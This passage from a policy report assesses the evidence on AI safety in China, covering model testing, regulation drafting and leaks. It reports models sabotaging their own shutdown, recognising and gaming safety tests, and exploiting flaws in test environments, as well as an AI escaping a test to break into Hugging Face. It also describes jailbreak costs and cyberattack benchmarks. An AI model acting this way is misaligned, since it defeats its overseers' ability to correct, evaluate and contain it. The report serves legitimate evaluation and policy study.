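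Finally, publishing can be risky for a company. A frank report gives competitors and journalists a list of a model's faults, and companies face no penalty for publishing nothing. This incentive to stay silent exists in any country and is consistent with the general fall in transparency, but there is little direct evidence that it motivates Chinese developers, because few companies would admit to it.

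Politics may add to the risk. Lee reports that when the foreign ministry dismissed American calls for a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese state media called them a "Cold War playbook". A developer that published a long document on loss of control that month might have seemed to be taking the American side. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post that Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, wrote the same month. Liu began to describe a future in which AI makes communism possible, then stopped for fear that censors would block the passage. But he wrote freely about being forced to join a "cruel arms race" to build the AI that would make his own skills worthless, which he evidently considered a less sensitive subject.

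Companies have also continued to discuss safety publicly despite the political climate. ByteDance advertised for safety researchers only weeks after the foreign ministry's remark. By the start of December, Thorbecke had cited Tencent's published evaluations of frontier risks and DeepSeek's inquiry into whether its model could escape control.

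## What can be inferred from testing Chinese models?

China Economic Review reported that Chinese developers publish safety results for few of their releases. However, the developers let anyone download many of the models. A foreign laboratory can run an open-weight model on its own computers, ask it for help with a cyberattack, and record whether it refuses and whether its answer works. The laboratory needs no permission from the developer or the Chinese government, and others can repeat the test on the same file.

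The largest models need expensive hardware, so testers often use a copy that someone else runs, which they reach through an application programming interface (API). Testers then depend on that operator, who may have added filters.

A capability test measures whether a model can do something, such as break into a simulated company network. A safeguard test measures whether it refuses harmful requests, including when someone uses a jailbreak. A behaviour test puts the model in a situation, such as an impending shutdown, and records what it does. Capability results are poor evidence of a developer's safety work, because a model can become much more capable while its safeguards stay the same.

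### Concordia's Frontier AI Risk Monitor

Concordia AI launched its Frontier AI Risk Monitor with a report on the third quarter of 2025. That report tracked models from 15 leading Chinese and foreign developers in four areas: cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks and loss of control. Concordia's post *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* describes a Capability Score, a Safety Score and a Risk Index. The post focuses mainly on models on the "Risk Pareto Frontier", meaning those for which no other model is both more capable and less safe.

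The index is hard to interpret without the separate scores for capability and safety. Suppose Concordia multiplied a model's capability score by its shortfall in safety, with both scores out of 100. A model that scored 40 for capability and 60 for safety would have a shortfall of 40 and an index of 1,600. If its successor scored 80 for capability and the same for safety, the index would double to 3,200, although the safeguards were no worse. Concordia found a similar pattern in real models, with reasoning models scoring far higher on capability than others but about the same on safety.

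Over the year to that first report, the highest index reached by any model rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biological risks, 17% for chemical risks and 50% for loss of control. Models from the same country had different results. OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models kept a low index throughout. DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen peaked early, then improved in every area except loss of control. Tencent's Hunyuan got much worse on biological risks, as did xAI's Grok, an American family, on loss of control. When Concordia tried 31 jailbreak methods, only the GPT and Claude families consistently scored above 80 out of 100.

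In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the platform on 19 July. Shortly afterward, it announced the severalfold rise in the indices and reported that several models had crossed a key threshold. Because the rise coincided with a new version, some of it may come from changes in the tests or the scoring. Scoring the same older models under both versions would show how much.

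Concordia also tests models for paying clients. DeepSeek hired it as the outside assessor for V4 Pro, and Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the monitor's four original areas plus harmful manipulation. Concordia designed and ran the tests, DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings, and the two agreed the fee in advance. These are good terms, but a tester that wants more work still has a reason to be lenient. Concordia found that V4 Pro was less capable of doing harm than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas, and considerably safer than its predecessor. It also published results unfavorable to DeepSeek, including how often the model sabotaged its own shutdown.

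### Foreign testers and their interests

The most prominent foreign tester of Chinese models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Department of Commerce. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, and warned of risks to US national security. Cost and adoption have little to do with safety, but they matter a great deal to the Commerce Department because it promotes American business. CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 in April 2026 and found it the most capable Chinese model it had assessed, but about eight months behind the American frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026).

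CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together in July 2026. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two main tests. One used 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measured how far a model could get towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 24%, but Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running whatever code an attacker chooses. The most capable American models reached that outcome in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

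The other test was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. That shows it can attack a small, badly defended network by itself once someone gives it a way in, although the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

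Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. But CAISI had switched off the system-level safeguards of the closed American models to measure their full capabilities, so the comparison can't show whose safeguards were better. Quoting only the capability results could suggest that Kimi K3 is less dangerous than the American models, and quoting only the sentence about safeguards could suggest the opposite.

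Simple ratios can also mislead. Remler stated in a threat assessment for CNAS (2026) that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. That could mean they follow 12 such instructions in 100 while American agents follow one, or 96 while American agents follow eight. The ratio also covers only one developer, whereas Remler was writing about seven.

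FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in Berkeley, measures a model's safeguards by what it would cost to break them. Its testers look for a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a subject, and estimate what an attacker using FAR.AI's tools would spend to find it. In July 2026 they tested four models, all American. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that $58 was enough to break xAI's Grok 4.5 in every subject tested, and $24 for cyberattacks alone. Breaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

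These results show that American safeguards vary too much between models to serve as a single standard for comparison with Chinese models, but they can't show how Chinese models would do. FAR.AI wants developers to adopt a minimum standard that it wrote, and large gaps between models help its case. It also withheld some of its attacks, which makes the results harder for others to check.

A newer source, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the American AI security company Gray Swan, covers many more models. It has reports on 78 and keeps its test questions private so that developers can't train on them. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported that open-weight models did worst as autonomous agents. Concordia had found in 2025 that open-weight and closed models were about equally safe except on biological risks. The two findings may differ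 because Gray Swan tested newer models or because it tested them as agents. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so readers of a ranking can easily confuse the effect of open weights with that of nationality. Comparing Chinese open-weight models with equally capable ones from other countries would help separate the two effects.

### CAICT's grades and its anonymous models

CAICT started its safety benchmark in 2024 and uses an industry alliance to persuade companies to take part. In July 2025 it tested how safely 15 models behaved as coding assistants. Nine came from Alibaba's Qwen series, four from Zhipu's GLM series and two from DeepSeek. According to ChinAI (2026), whose author had at first overlooked these tests, CAICT graded them as follows.

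| CAICT's grade | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable risk | 1 |
| Low risk | 3 |
| Medium risk | 9 |
| High risk | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 were therefore at medium or high risk. The tester was frank to report this, given that it is state-affiliated and relies on the companies' cooperation. The grades cover only coding, so they don't measure risks related to biological weapons.

CAICT doesn't name the models in most of its other results. For example, it reported that "a domestic reasoning large model released in 2025" produced harmful content at a rate 200% higher when testers tried to induce it. This means the rate tripled, but it could have risen from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%. A foreign laboratory can't find out, because it doesn't know which model to download. For the same reason, no one can check a year later whether the developer has fixed the problem.

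Test results are much more useful when they name the model. Researchers at Peking University found that DeepSeek's R1 could get stuck in endless reasoning when given the phrase "The distance between two paths in a tree", which anyone with a copy of R1 can try. CAICT also named R1 in a joint test with Ant Group, which found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories. CAICT called this a "new type of content security risk", so the finding is more useful to a content regulator than to someone worried about catastrophe.

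Companies may participate only if they are kept anonymous. If so, CAICT's aggregate results could be more representative than a public ranking, because anonymous companies have less reason to submit only their best models. The results are decent evidence that the problems exist in China and that a state body knows about them, but they can't show which companies are responsible.

### A downloaded model and a Chinese service

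Chinese rules on generative AI mostly apply to services that companies offer to the public. For instance, since 15 July 2026, platforms hosting chatbots with human-like personas have had to submit a security assessment if they have over 100,000 monthly users, according to ASPI's newsletter AI Under Heaven. A company can meet such rules partly with filters that check what users type and what the model answers. Someone abroad who downloads the model doesn't get those filters. Testing the downloaded model can therefore understate how well Chinese users are protected, and testing the service can overstate how safe the model is for people who download it.

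Concordia's assessment of V4 Pro shows how much safety results depend on the test setup. In the relevant cases, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down 40% of the time without guardrails and 12% of the time with them. Jailbreaks that adapted to the model's answers lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18 to 47 points, most of all on biological risks. With guardrails, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models.

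People who download a model can also remove the refusals its developer trained into it. In *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, Hall (2026) quotes Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, who argues that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model", including what an agent has permission to do. So even if a model gets a perfect score as released, a determined attacker may still be able to misuse it.

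The language of the prompts can also affect the results. A model might refuse a request in Chinese but answer it in English, or the reverse. Developers prepare for the Chinese regulator with banks of questions aimed at Chinese users, whereas foreign laboratories mostly use benchmarks written in English. Testers can easily check for such differences by running every prompt in both languages. Until they do, a poor result in English is weak evidence of how the model treats users in China.

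### Models that recognise tests

A newer problem, which affects tests of behaviour everywhere, is that models can recognise when they are being tested. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu with scenarios developed by Anthropic, in which a model's goals or continued operation come under threat. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported in June that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never recognising such tests to doing so nearly as often as American ones (the rate for Claude 4.5 Opus was almost 80%). DeepSeek's V4 Pro described one scenario as probably fictional in its reasoning. Neo Research attributed the rise to the models becoming more capable in general.

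Clement Neo, the laboratory's founder, worries that developers' own tests may no longer reflect how a model behaves in real use. A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. If it does, it might behave better than usual, as drivers do when they see a police car, or it might treat the scenario as a story and play the rogue AI that the plot seems to call for.

Concordia found that V4 Pro frequently recognised the shutdown benchmark as a test, and advised caution with the results. The 40% figure could therefore be too high or too low. This also makes versions harder to compare, because if a new one misbehaves less than the old one, its developer may have improved its training, or the model may have become better at recognising tests.

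Capability tests are more reliable. A model can fail on purpose, but it can't fake taking over a simulated network, so Kimi K3's one complete attack is stronger evidence about its abilities than its nine failures. A success can still mislead if the model cheats. Concordia noticed that V4 Pro sometimes searched for the answers or exploited flaws in the test environment, so its staff audited the logs.

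The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* describes Neo Research as one of the few independent laboratories that systematically test Chinese models, since most testing developed around OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A dangerous behaviour in a lesser-known Chinese model could therefore easily go unnoticed.

### Neglect, lack of skill or choice?

China Media Project asked why a country "so fixated on AI regulation" was behind the United States in protecting its models from misuse. It argued that outsiders should check China's promises against what they can observe, and that well-connected groups such as Concordia AI amplify those promises. That check is sensible, but using it to judge the government's sincerity takes two inferences, one from the model to its developer and another from the developer to the state.

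Test results are weaker evidence about the Chinese state than about a model's developer. In an interview described by ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan explained that Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. It relies mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". A model that helps with cyberattacks may therefore break no rule. Its weakness is good evidence that the government hasn't made such safeguards compulsory, but not of how worried officials are. Similarly, it cost $58 to break Grok's safeguards, but few people would use that to judge the US government's sincerity about AI safety.

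Outsiders can learn more about a developer from a weak safeguard, though the weakness has several possible explanations. One is neglect. CAISI found both censorship and security shortcomings in DeepSeek's models, which suggests that the company knew how to train a model to avoid a subject and had put more effort into the subjects that Chinese regulators check. But refusing a plain question is much easier than withstanding a skilled attacker, so lack of skill may also have played a part. According to FAR.AI, the strongest American safeguards took more than a year of steady investment. It adds that most of the methods are public and developers elsewhere can copy them, so lack of skill becomes a less plausible explanation over time.

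A company may also choose to make its model refuse fewer requests. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. When Hugging Face investigated, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it used a Chinese open-weight model. A developer could reasonably want customers like Hugging Face, even though a model that refuses less also helps attackers.

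Repeated tests can help distinguish these explanations. Moonshot curbed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro within about three months of the British and American tests of Kimi K3. There is no evidence that the tests prompted the change, but the change makes simple neglect a less likely explanation for what Moonshot does now. Because the change is in the model itself, it also applies to downloaded copies, unlike a filter on a website.

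## What do insiders and leaked documents reveal about discussions in ministries and the Party?

Outsiders can learn something about a developer by testing its model, but not what officials argued about before deciding which tests to require. Chinese ministries don't publish minutes of their meetings on AI or their objections to one another's drafts. According to *Public Consultation and Policy Change in China's Cyber Governance* (Brussee, 2026), CAC invites the public to comment on its draft rules but never releases the comments, and it has no public inventory of its responsibilities and internal structure. CAC is a Party body that also operates under a government name. It has only put drafts out for comment under the government name, so outsiders can't follow how it writes the documents it issues for the Party.

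Leaders also receive reports that the public never sees. Journalists at Xinhua, the state news agency, write some of them, and companies write others. While officials were drafting China's e-commerce law, internet companies sent reports directly to the leadership and won its support, and the draft came to include the companies' existing practices.

Most of what AI companies tell CAC is private too. The public entries in its algorithm registry give little more than a product's name, its purpose and a short non-technical description. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, learned more from a user manual that CAC had posted for companies, which contains screenshots of the forms. Developers must list the datasets they trained on, disclose whether the input data includes biometric or identity information, and upload a security self-assessment. CAC keeps these answers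 private to protect trade secrets.

Since 2023, registration has worked more like a licence application. CAC accepts a registration only once it is satisfied with the model, and in the early months it decided what counted as "safe enough" through informal exchanges with each company. The manual shows what companies must put on the forms, but it doesn't cover what officials asked in those exchanges. Outsiders would probably not know if CAC had ever questioned a developer about biological weapons.

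### Working backwards from a finished rule

Sheehan gets around this secrecy by starting from a published regulation and tracing its contents backwards. He splits the text into terms and requirements, then looks for earlier uses of each in state media, academic work, company reports and older rules. Where he can, he also asks people who took part. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) describes the process he was trying to reconstruct as a "policy funnel" with four layers: events in the world, Xi's priorities and Party ideology, public debate, and the bureaucracy.

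Sheehan's best-supported case is a provision in the 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms that protects workers whose schedules an algorithm sets, which seems out of place in a regulation about online content. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* had published an exposé of food delivery apps, which set such short delivery times that drivers ran red lights. The article drew on years of surveys by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. In July 2021 the State Council told delivery platforms to improve their algorithms, and CAC published a draft containing the provision that August. Advisers who had helped with the drafting told Sheehan that the article and the outcry were the reason for the provision, and its text and timing are consistent with their account.

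The evidence is thinner for the 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", CAC's term for content that AI generates or alters. Officials had been worried about deepfakes. In May 2020, the research institute of the technology company Tencent published a report in which it called the word "deepfake" unscientific and proposed "deep synthesis", a term that had never appeared in state media before. The Party's Central Committee still used "deepfake" that December, but by January 2022 the new term was in the title of CAC's draft. Sheehan couldn't establish whether Tencent had lobbied for it or officials had picked it up themselves.

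It is also unclear whether Tencent gained from the change. Its report had advertised many uses of the technology besides face-swapping, and CAC's definition covered many of them, including generated text and image enhancement. Officials may have planned a broad rule anyway, or they may have got the idea from Tencent.

Sheehan found too many possible origins for the algorithm registry to single one out. A Chinese legal scholar had called for one in 2016. During CAC's consultations, an expert pointed to a directory of algorithms that New York City's agencies use. China also had a long tradition of registering things, from books to websites. Any of these could have led to the registry by itself, and a resemblance between two texts doesn't prove that the drafters of one had the other in mind.

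Smaller clues can show who worked on a rule. CAC has more than a dozen bureaus and doesn't disclose which one drafts a rule, but each draft names the office that will receive comments, and that office probably wrote it. This suggests that CAC's legal bureau wrote the rules on recommendation algorithms, while its cybersecurity coordination bureau wrote the first draft on generative AI. The final version of the algorithm rules added both a ban on monopolistic practices and the signature of the market regulator, which is responsible for stopping them.

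Some of this evidence was publicly available before the rules were published. In 2019 CAC asked an industry alliance that CAICT leads in practice to form a committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A slide deck on the alliance's website summarised the committee's first year, including a draft pledge for companies and technical requirements for news apps. Anyone who found the deck in 2020 had more than a year's notice of what CAC would regulate.

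However, tracing works only for rules that exist. If an official proposed compulsory tests of whether AI models can help with weapons and a colleague rejected the idea, researchers would have no published provision to trace. The method is therefore much better for explaining why a regulation mentions delivery drivers than why it omits frontier AI risk.

### The draft and final rules on generative AI

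CAC published its draft rules on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final version appeared on 13 July. Sun and Zeng compared the two texts article by article in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*. The table combines their main findings with some of Brussee's and Sheehan's.

| Subject | April draft | July final version |
|---|---|---|
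| Research and internal use | Not clearly exempt | Exempt if the public can't use the service |
| Training data | Providers must ensure that it is accurate, objective and diverse | Providers must take effective measures to improve it |
| Illegal output | Providers must prevent a repeat within three months | Providers must stop it, remove it and report it |
| Penalties in the rules themselves | Fines of up to 100,000 yuan, suspension or termination | Suspension |
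| Profiling users from what they type | Banned | No specific ban |
| Registration | Required | Required for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people |
| Issued by | CAC | CAC and six other agencies |

Brussee thinks the exemption for research and internal use reversed a core principle. Sun and Zeng describe the draft as ambiguous on this point, which would make the change partly a clarification. Either way, few outsiders predicted it. When DigiChina asked ten experts about the draft in April, none explicitly raised the possibility of a major overhaul.

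Companies clearly gained from the changes. Baidu, SenseTime and others had commented on the draft, as had research institutes affiliated with the industry ministry, and Sun and Zeng think this feedback contributed to the revisions. Some legal experts also published criticisms and sent them to CAC. A provider can't guarantee in advance that everything a generative model produces will be true, because the output depends on what users ask for. CAC could have accepted that argument simply because it was right.

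The ministries responsible for economic development probably gained influence too. The best evidence is the articles that appear only in the final version, which promote chips, computing infrastructure and the sharing of public data. The industry ministry and the NDRC, which both signed the final version, handle those subjects. A content regulator would have had little reason to add those articles. The softer wording on training data is weaker evidence, because almost anyone who commented could have asked for it.

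CAC still kept the registry and its control over what chatbots tell the public. In October TC260, which Brussee describes as under CAC's purview, published a draft standard that set numerical thresholds for the vaguer requirements. For example, a model would have to give acceptable answers to more than 90% of sensitive prompts before its developer could register it. Some of the strictness had moved from the regulation to a technical document. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* recounts that companies pushed back on the standard too, and that a requirement to blacklist certain sources of training data disappeared from later versions.

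Users fared worse because they lost the ban on profiling. This fits Angela Zhang's argument in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the rules' main effect was to inform companies of the state's support and help coordinate their efforts. But the rules also required companies to change what their chatbots said in order to register them.

The dates make it harder to tell who persuaded whom. In the order issuing the rules, CAC says it approved them at a meeting on 23 May, only 13 days after the comment period ended. The order is dated 10 July and records the agreement of the six other agencies, but it doesn't show how the text read on 23 May. If CAC had already softened the text by then, the public comments or CAC's own second thoughts are the more likely cause. If the changes came in the following seven weeks, the other agencies probably insisted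 on them.

A shift in mood among the top leaders could also explain the changes. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, noted that the rules came out a day after Premier Li Qiang publicly encouraged the big technology companies. His encouragement can't have caused the changes, because the order is dated two days before it, but both could reflect the same decision by the leadership.

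### Twenty-five drafts

Brussee looked for a pattern in such changes. He collected every CAC document from 2014 to 2023 for which he could find both a public draft and a final version, 25 pairs in all. One of his measures, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words that appear in both versions divided by the number that appear in either. It ranges from 0 for texts with no words in common to 1 for texts with the same vocabulary.

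He then classified the subjects by how strong he thought CAC's preferences were. The median similarity was 0.53 for subjects where he judged them weak, such as consumer protection, and 0.78 for subjects where he judged them strong, such as censorship and critical infrastructure. CAC revised its drafts much less on subjects where he thought it had strong preferences. The generative AI rules were the second most heavily revised of all.

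Drafts also tended to change more when more agencies signed the final version. The correlation between the number of agencies and the similarity of the two texts was −0.25 or −0.38, depending on the measure of similarity. With only 25 pairs, correlations of that size could easily be due to chance. The correlation became much stronger when Brussee excluded one set of cybersecurity rules, which 13 agencies had issued together and which barely changed, but more data is needed to confirm a pattern that depends on excluding the case that fits it worst. Drafts on new technologies or socially contentious subjects didn't clearly change more than others.

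Counting words can't distinguish important changes from trivial ones. Deleting a single "not" could reverse a rule but barely change its score. Brussee also cautions that closed-door negotiations may continue during the comment period, so a change that follows public consultation isn't necessarily a result of it.

More recent rules offer a fairer test because one observer made his predictions in advance. In December 2025 CAC published draft rules on AI companions, chatbots that simulate a human personality. Chen He, who manages data compliance at a securities firm, wrote on WeChat that companies would object to the cost of complying. One problem was an article that required companies to get users' separate consent before training models on their conversations, whereas existing standards let companies use such data by default if users could easily opt out.

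Jeffrey Ding translated the post for ChinAI and predicted that CAC would weaken another provision, which required training data to reflect "core socialist values". CAC and four other agencies issued the final rules on 10 April 2026, according to a University of Cologne blog, so anyone can now compare the draft and final versions of each provision. If both provisions survived intact, the 2023 rules would look less typical.

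### What a participant remembers

Zhang Linghan, the lead author of the scholars' draft AI law, is one of the best-known advisers on China's AI rules. TIME's *Zhang Linghan* (2024), a profile in its list of influential people in AI, attributes much of China's progress in regulating AI to her influence. As evidence, it cites her seats on expert committees at the industry and police ministries and her part in consultations on many laws and regulations. Geopolitechs also describes her as an active contributor to the consultations, and discloses that she is a close friend of its author.

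These are good reasons to think officials listen to her, but not that she determined the outcome. CAC may consult more than a hundred experts on a single regulation, according to Sheehan. It asks some for general comments and others to draft passages, and doesn't always reveal who did what. Some advisers publicize their role, but those who do so most aren't necessarily the most influential.

In *Progressive AI regulation* (2026), an essay for China Daily, Zhang presents each set of rules as a response to a concrete problem. She writes that the 2023 rules concentrated on services and left companies room to develop models, and that the word "interim" in their title signalled openness to change. She reveals less about the process than the profile does, mentioning neither her own role nor any dispute.

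CAC added "interim" and clearly exempted research only when it revised the April draft. The approach Zhang describes as coherent was at least partly the result of an argument. This kind of omission is harder to notice than boasting. An adviser who still works with officials has little reason to tell foreign readers that the officials' first draft was unworkable.

Participants are more convincing when they admit they had little effect. DigiChina's *Forum* on the scholars' AI law describes an interview with Zhou Hanhua, whose team drafted a personal information law at the request of a government office and finished it in 2005. The effort then stalled for years, and the draft was out of date by the time officials resumed work. A government invitation is therefore weak evidence that an expert's ideas will become law. The evidence of influence is stronger when an expert published a specific proposal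 before it appeared in an official text, as some critics of the April 2023 draft did.

### Two accounts of the same meeting

China and the United States both publish accounts of their talks, so outsiders can compare the two, which they can't do for China's domestic meetings. Xi and Trump met in South Korea in the autumn of 2025. According to the Chinese account, Xi said that the two countries had "good prospects for cooperation" in AI and other fields. Concordia AI reported that the American side didn't acknowledge discussing AI.

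Xi may have made the remark in passing, and the Americans may have thought it too vague to mention. It could also have been a prepared line that led to no discussion. The two accounts don't contradict each other, since neither government claimed to give a full record. They show that Beijing wanted the public to know Xi had raised AI, and that Washington saw no need to say so.

Concordia took the remark as a possible sign that China wanted to resume the official dialogue on AI, last held in May 2024. This cautious reading of one vague sentence held up well, as the two governments agreed on a new dialogue in May 2026. A one-sided readout can therefore be useful evidence of what one government wants, even if it is a poor record of what the two discussed.

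The 2024 dialogue in Geneva shows how little such accounts may contain. The White House said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and China's foreign ministry said it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI. Neither government published a transcript. A foreign ministry official responsible for North America led the Chinese delegation, which suggests that Beijing treated the meeting mainly as diplomacy.

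Graylin and colleagues expected the next Trump–Xi summit on 24 September 2026 and thought that AI governance might come up there. Xi said in Washington that month that AI must stay under human control, but that was already a stock phrase and doesn't reveal what either side asked for or offered in private. Who China sends to the new dialogue would be more informative. If CAC or the industry ministry sent the people who run its tests, that would suggest that Beijing expected a technical discussion.

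### Leaks from contractors

Leaked documents have a great advantage over readouts and interviews because they weren't written for outsiders. The best-known leaks from China in recent years concern hacking, surveillance and censorship.

In February 2024 somebody posted several hundred internal files from i-Soon, a Shanghai hacking contractor, on GitHub. Two employees told the Associated Press that the company and the police were investigating the leak, which is good evidence that the files were real. American prosecutors later charged eight people from the company and two Chinese police officers. The files included contracts, sales material and chat logs in which staff complained about their pay. They show what police and security agencies bought and how much they paid, but not the discussions in which the agencies decided what they needed.

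In September 2025, a group of news organisations and rights groups, including Amnesty International, published findings from more than 100,000 leaked documents belonging to Geedge Networks, a company that sells internet-filtering systems. They had spent months examining the files and had checked parts of them against other evidence, such as trade records. The documents showed that Geedge had supplied technology resembling China's national firewall to Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar. They are excellent evidence of how the equipment works and who bought it, but much poorer evidence of whether Party leaders planned these exports or the company was simply looking for customers.

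One leak did involve large language models. In March 2025 TechCrunch reported that a security researcher had found a dataset in an unprotected database on a Baidu server. It contained 133,000 examples of material for a language model to flag, on subjects such as corruption, rural poverty and Taiwan. Xiao Qiang, who studies Chinese censorship at Berkeley, examined it and considered it clear evidence that the government or its affiliates wanted to use language models for repression. But nobody established who had built the dataset, and the entries did not show whether any authority had ordered the system or was using it.

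Censorship instructions leak more often. China Digital Times publishes orders that officials have sent to editors and websites, and usually omits the name of the issuing office to protect its source. Officials give some of these orders by telephone, so the published wording may come from an editor's notes. Readers can sometimes check an order by seeing whether Chinese websites obey it. A matching wave of deletions is good evidence that the order was real, though it doesn't show why officials gave it.

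None of these leaks contains a debate among officials about frontier AI risk. The leaked email about ByteDance's new alignment department is closer to the subject, but it came from a company and concerned a change that ByteDance was about to advertise to job applicants anyway.

Many leaks come from contractors, which keep contracts, manuals and customer records on ordinary commercial computers. Many employees can copy these files, and some are badly paid or angry with their managers. A ministry's internal report on AI risk, by contrast, might reach only a few dozen officials, who could go to prison for disclosing it. People who take that kind of risk also tend to want to expose an abuse, which a memo about testing standards wouldn't do.

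The result is a strong selection effect. The leaked documents are good evidence that the Chinese state uses technology for control, but someone who relied on them alone would think control was its only use for AI. They can't show how much attention officials give to other dangers.

### Officials without names

Journalists sometimes learn more about these discussions by promising sources anonymity. The Wall Street Journal described a meeting at which ByteDance staff explained the company's algorithms to CAC. It reported that the officials "displayed little understanding of the technical details" and that the company's representatives had to use metaphors. No official document would have included that. But the description most likely came from the company's side, and a company facing new rules has an interest in making its regulator look ignorant. The meeting also took place in the early days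 of the registry, and CAC's staff have handled many filings since then.

Other reports concern decisions that officials haven't announced. Reuters and the Financial Times, for example, both carried the July 2026 story about possible limits on foreign access to China's best models. Coverage by two news organisations is stronger evidence than coverage by one only if they had different sources, and readers usually can't tell whether they did. Even an accurate report that officials are "considering" a measure may describe one department's proposal, or a proposal that somebody leaked to see how companies would react.

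Such reports become more useful once public evidence confirms or contradicts them. A report that names a ministry, a measure and a rough date is easier to check than one about a general mood in Beijing, so it deserves more weight.

### Is Chinese policymaking really so opaque?

Sheehan argued in 2023 that Chinese debates over AI regulation were "unusually lively and open". He thought this was partly because the subject was technical and new, so ministries and state companies didn't yet have interests to defend. Much evidence supports him. Since 2018 the State Council has required ministries to seek comments on nearly all major new regulations, and a compliance manager can criticise a draft on WeChat under his own name.

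Officials also publish their thinking. *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (MLex, April 2026) reported on a journal article about how China should legislate on AI by Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the legislature's legal commission. MLex had earlier concluded from a speech that lawmakers seemed receptive to companies' argument that existing laws were enough. Someone who followed such articles would have been less surprised when the AI law disappeared from the State Council's plan. Foreigners who call the system a black box have often not read the available material, some of which is only in Chinese.

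But much of this openness concerns how to carry out a policy rather than whether to have it. People can send CAC comments by email, by post or through a government portal, but CAC doesn't have to answer them. The most important exchanges, between CAC and other ministries, happen before the public sees a draft and again after the comment period closes. Sheehan wrote that most of the drafting happened out of public view. He was describing the years before AI became a regular subject for the Politburo and for summits with the United States.

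Brussee's results suggest that consultation has the least effect where the Party's preferences are strongest, and he expects the growing emphasis on national security to reduce its benefits further. Scholars and standards engineers have so far discussed frontier AI risk fairly freely. If China's leaders came to see loss of control as an urgent threat to national security, they might well move the discussion into closed meetings. Outsiders would then see fewer articles and drafts on the subject, and could easily mistake the leaders' greater concern for a loss of interest.

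## Where have observers been wrong, and which way do the errors run?

People usually discover errors about AI safety in China only by rechecking old claims, which few have time to do. In the few cases known so far, observers understated China's activity about as often as they overstated it.

### A benchmark that seemed to shrink

In mid-2025 Jeffrey Ding checked whether developers were still maintaining three Chinese safety benchmarks he had covered when they were new. ChinAI's *Abandoned?* reported that only CAICT still published regular results, and that its tests seemed to be narrowing. The first version, in April 2024, included questions on "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", but the May 2025 update tested only for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

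Ding repeated this view in early 2026 after reading half of a CAICT report. He withdrew it later that year, writing in ChinAI that he had "wrongly determined" that the benchmark's scope had shrunk, because he had missed CAICT's detailed tests of 15 coding models.

Ding judged himself a little too harshly. CAICT released the coding tests in July 2025, and his original post was already on a reading list dated June, so his first judgement wasn't wrong about those tests. His mistake was repeating it in 2026, when the tests had been public for about six months. He had overlooked a published document, and the error made China look less active than it was.

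The correction also addresses only part of the criticism. Tests of coding models show that CAICT looked at more than hallucinations, but not that it had resumed testing for power-seeking. Its decision in February 2026 to add deception and loss of control to the benchmark addresses the criticism better.

The other two benchmarks had stopped without any announcement. SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that ranks models, had last updated its safety benchmark in January 2024, although it still posted results from its other tests about once a week. The page for Flames, from Shanghai AI Lab and Fudan University, hadn't changed since 11 December 2023, a month after its release. Because nobody recorded that the work had stopped, someone could have listed both in 2025 as working safety tests, which would have made China look more active than it was. Ding acknowledged that "abandoned" was probably too harsh,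 since companies can run these tests themselves. SuperCLUE had also produced a separate security benchmark with a research institute of the police ministry.

### A new hub and a missing laboratory
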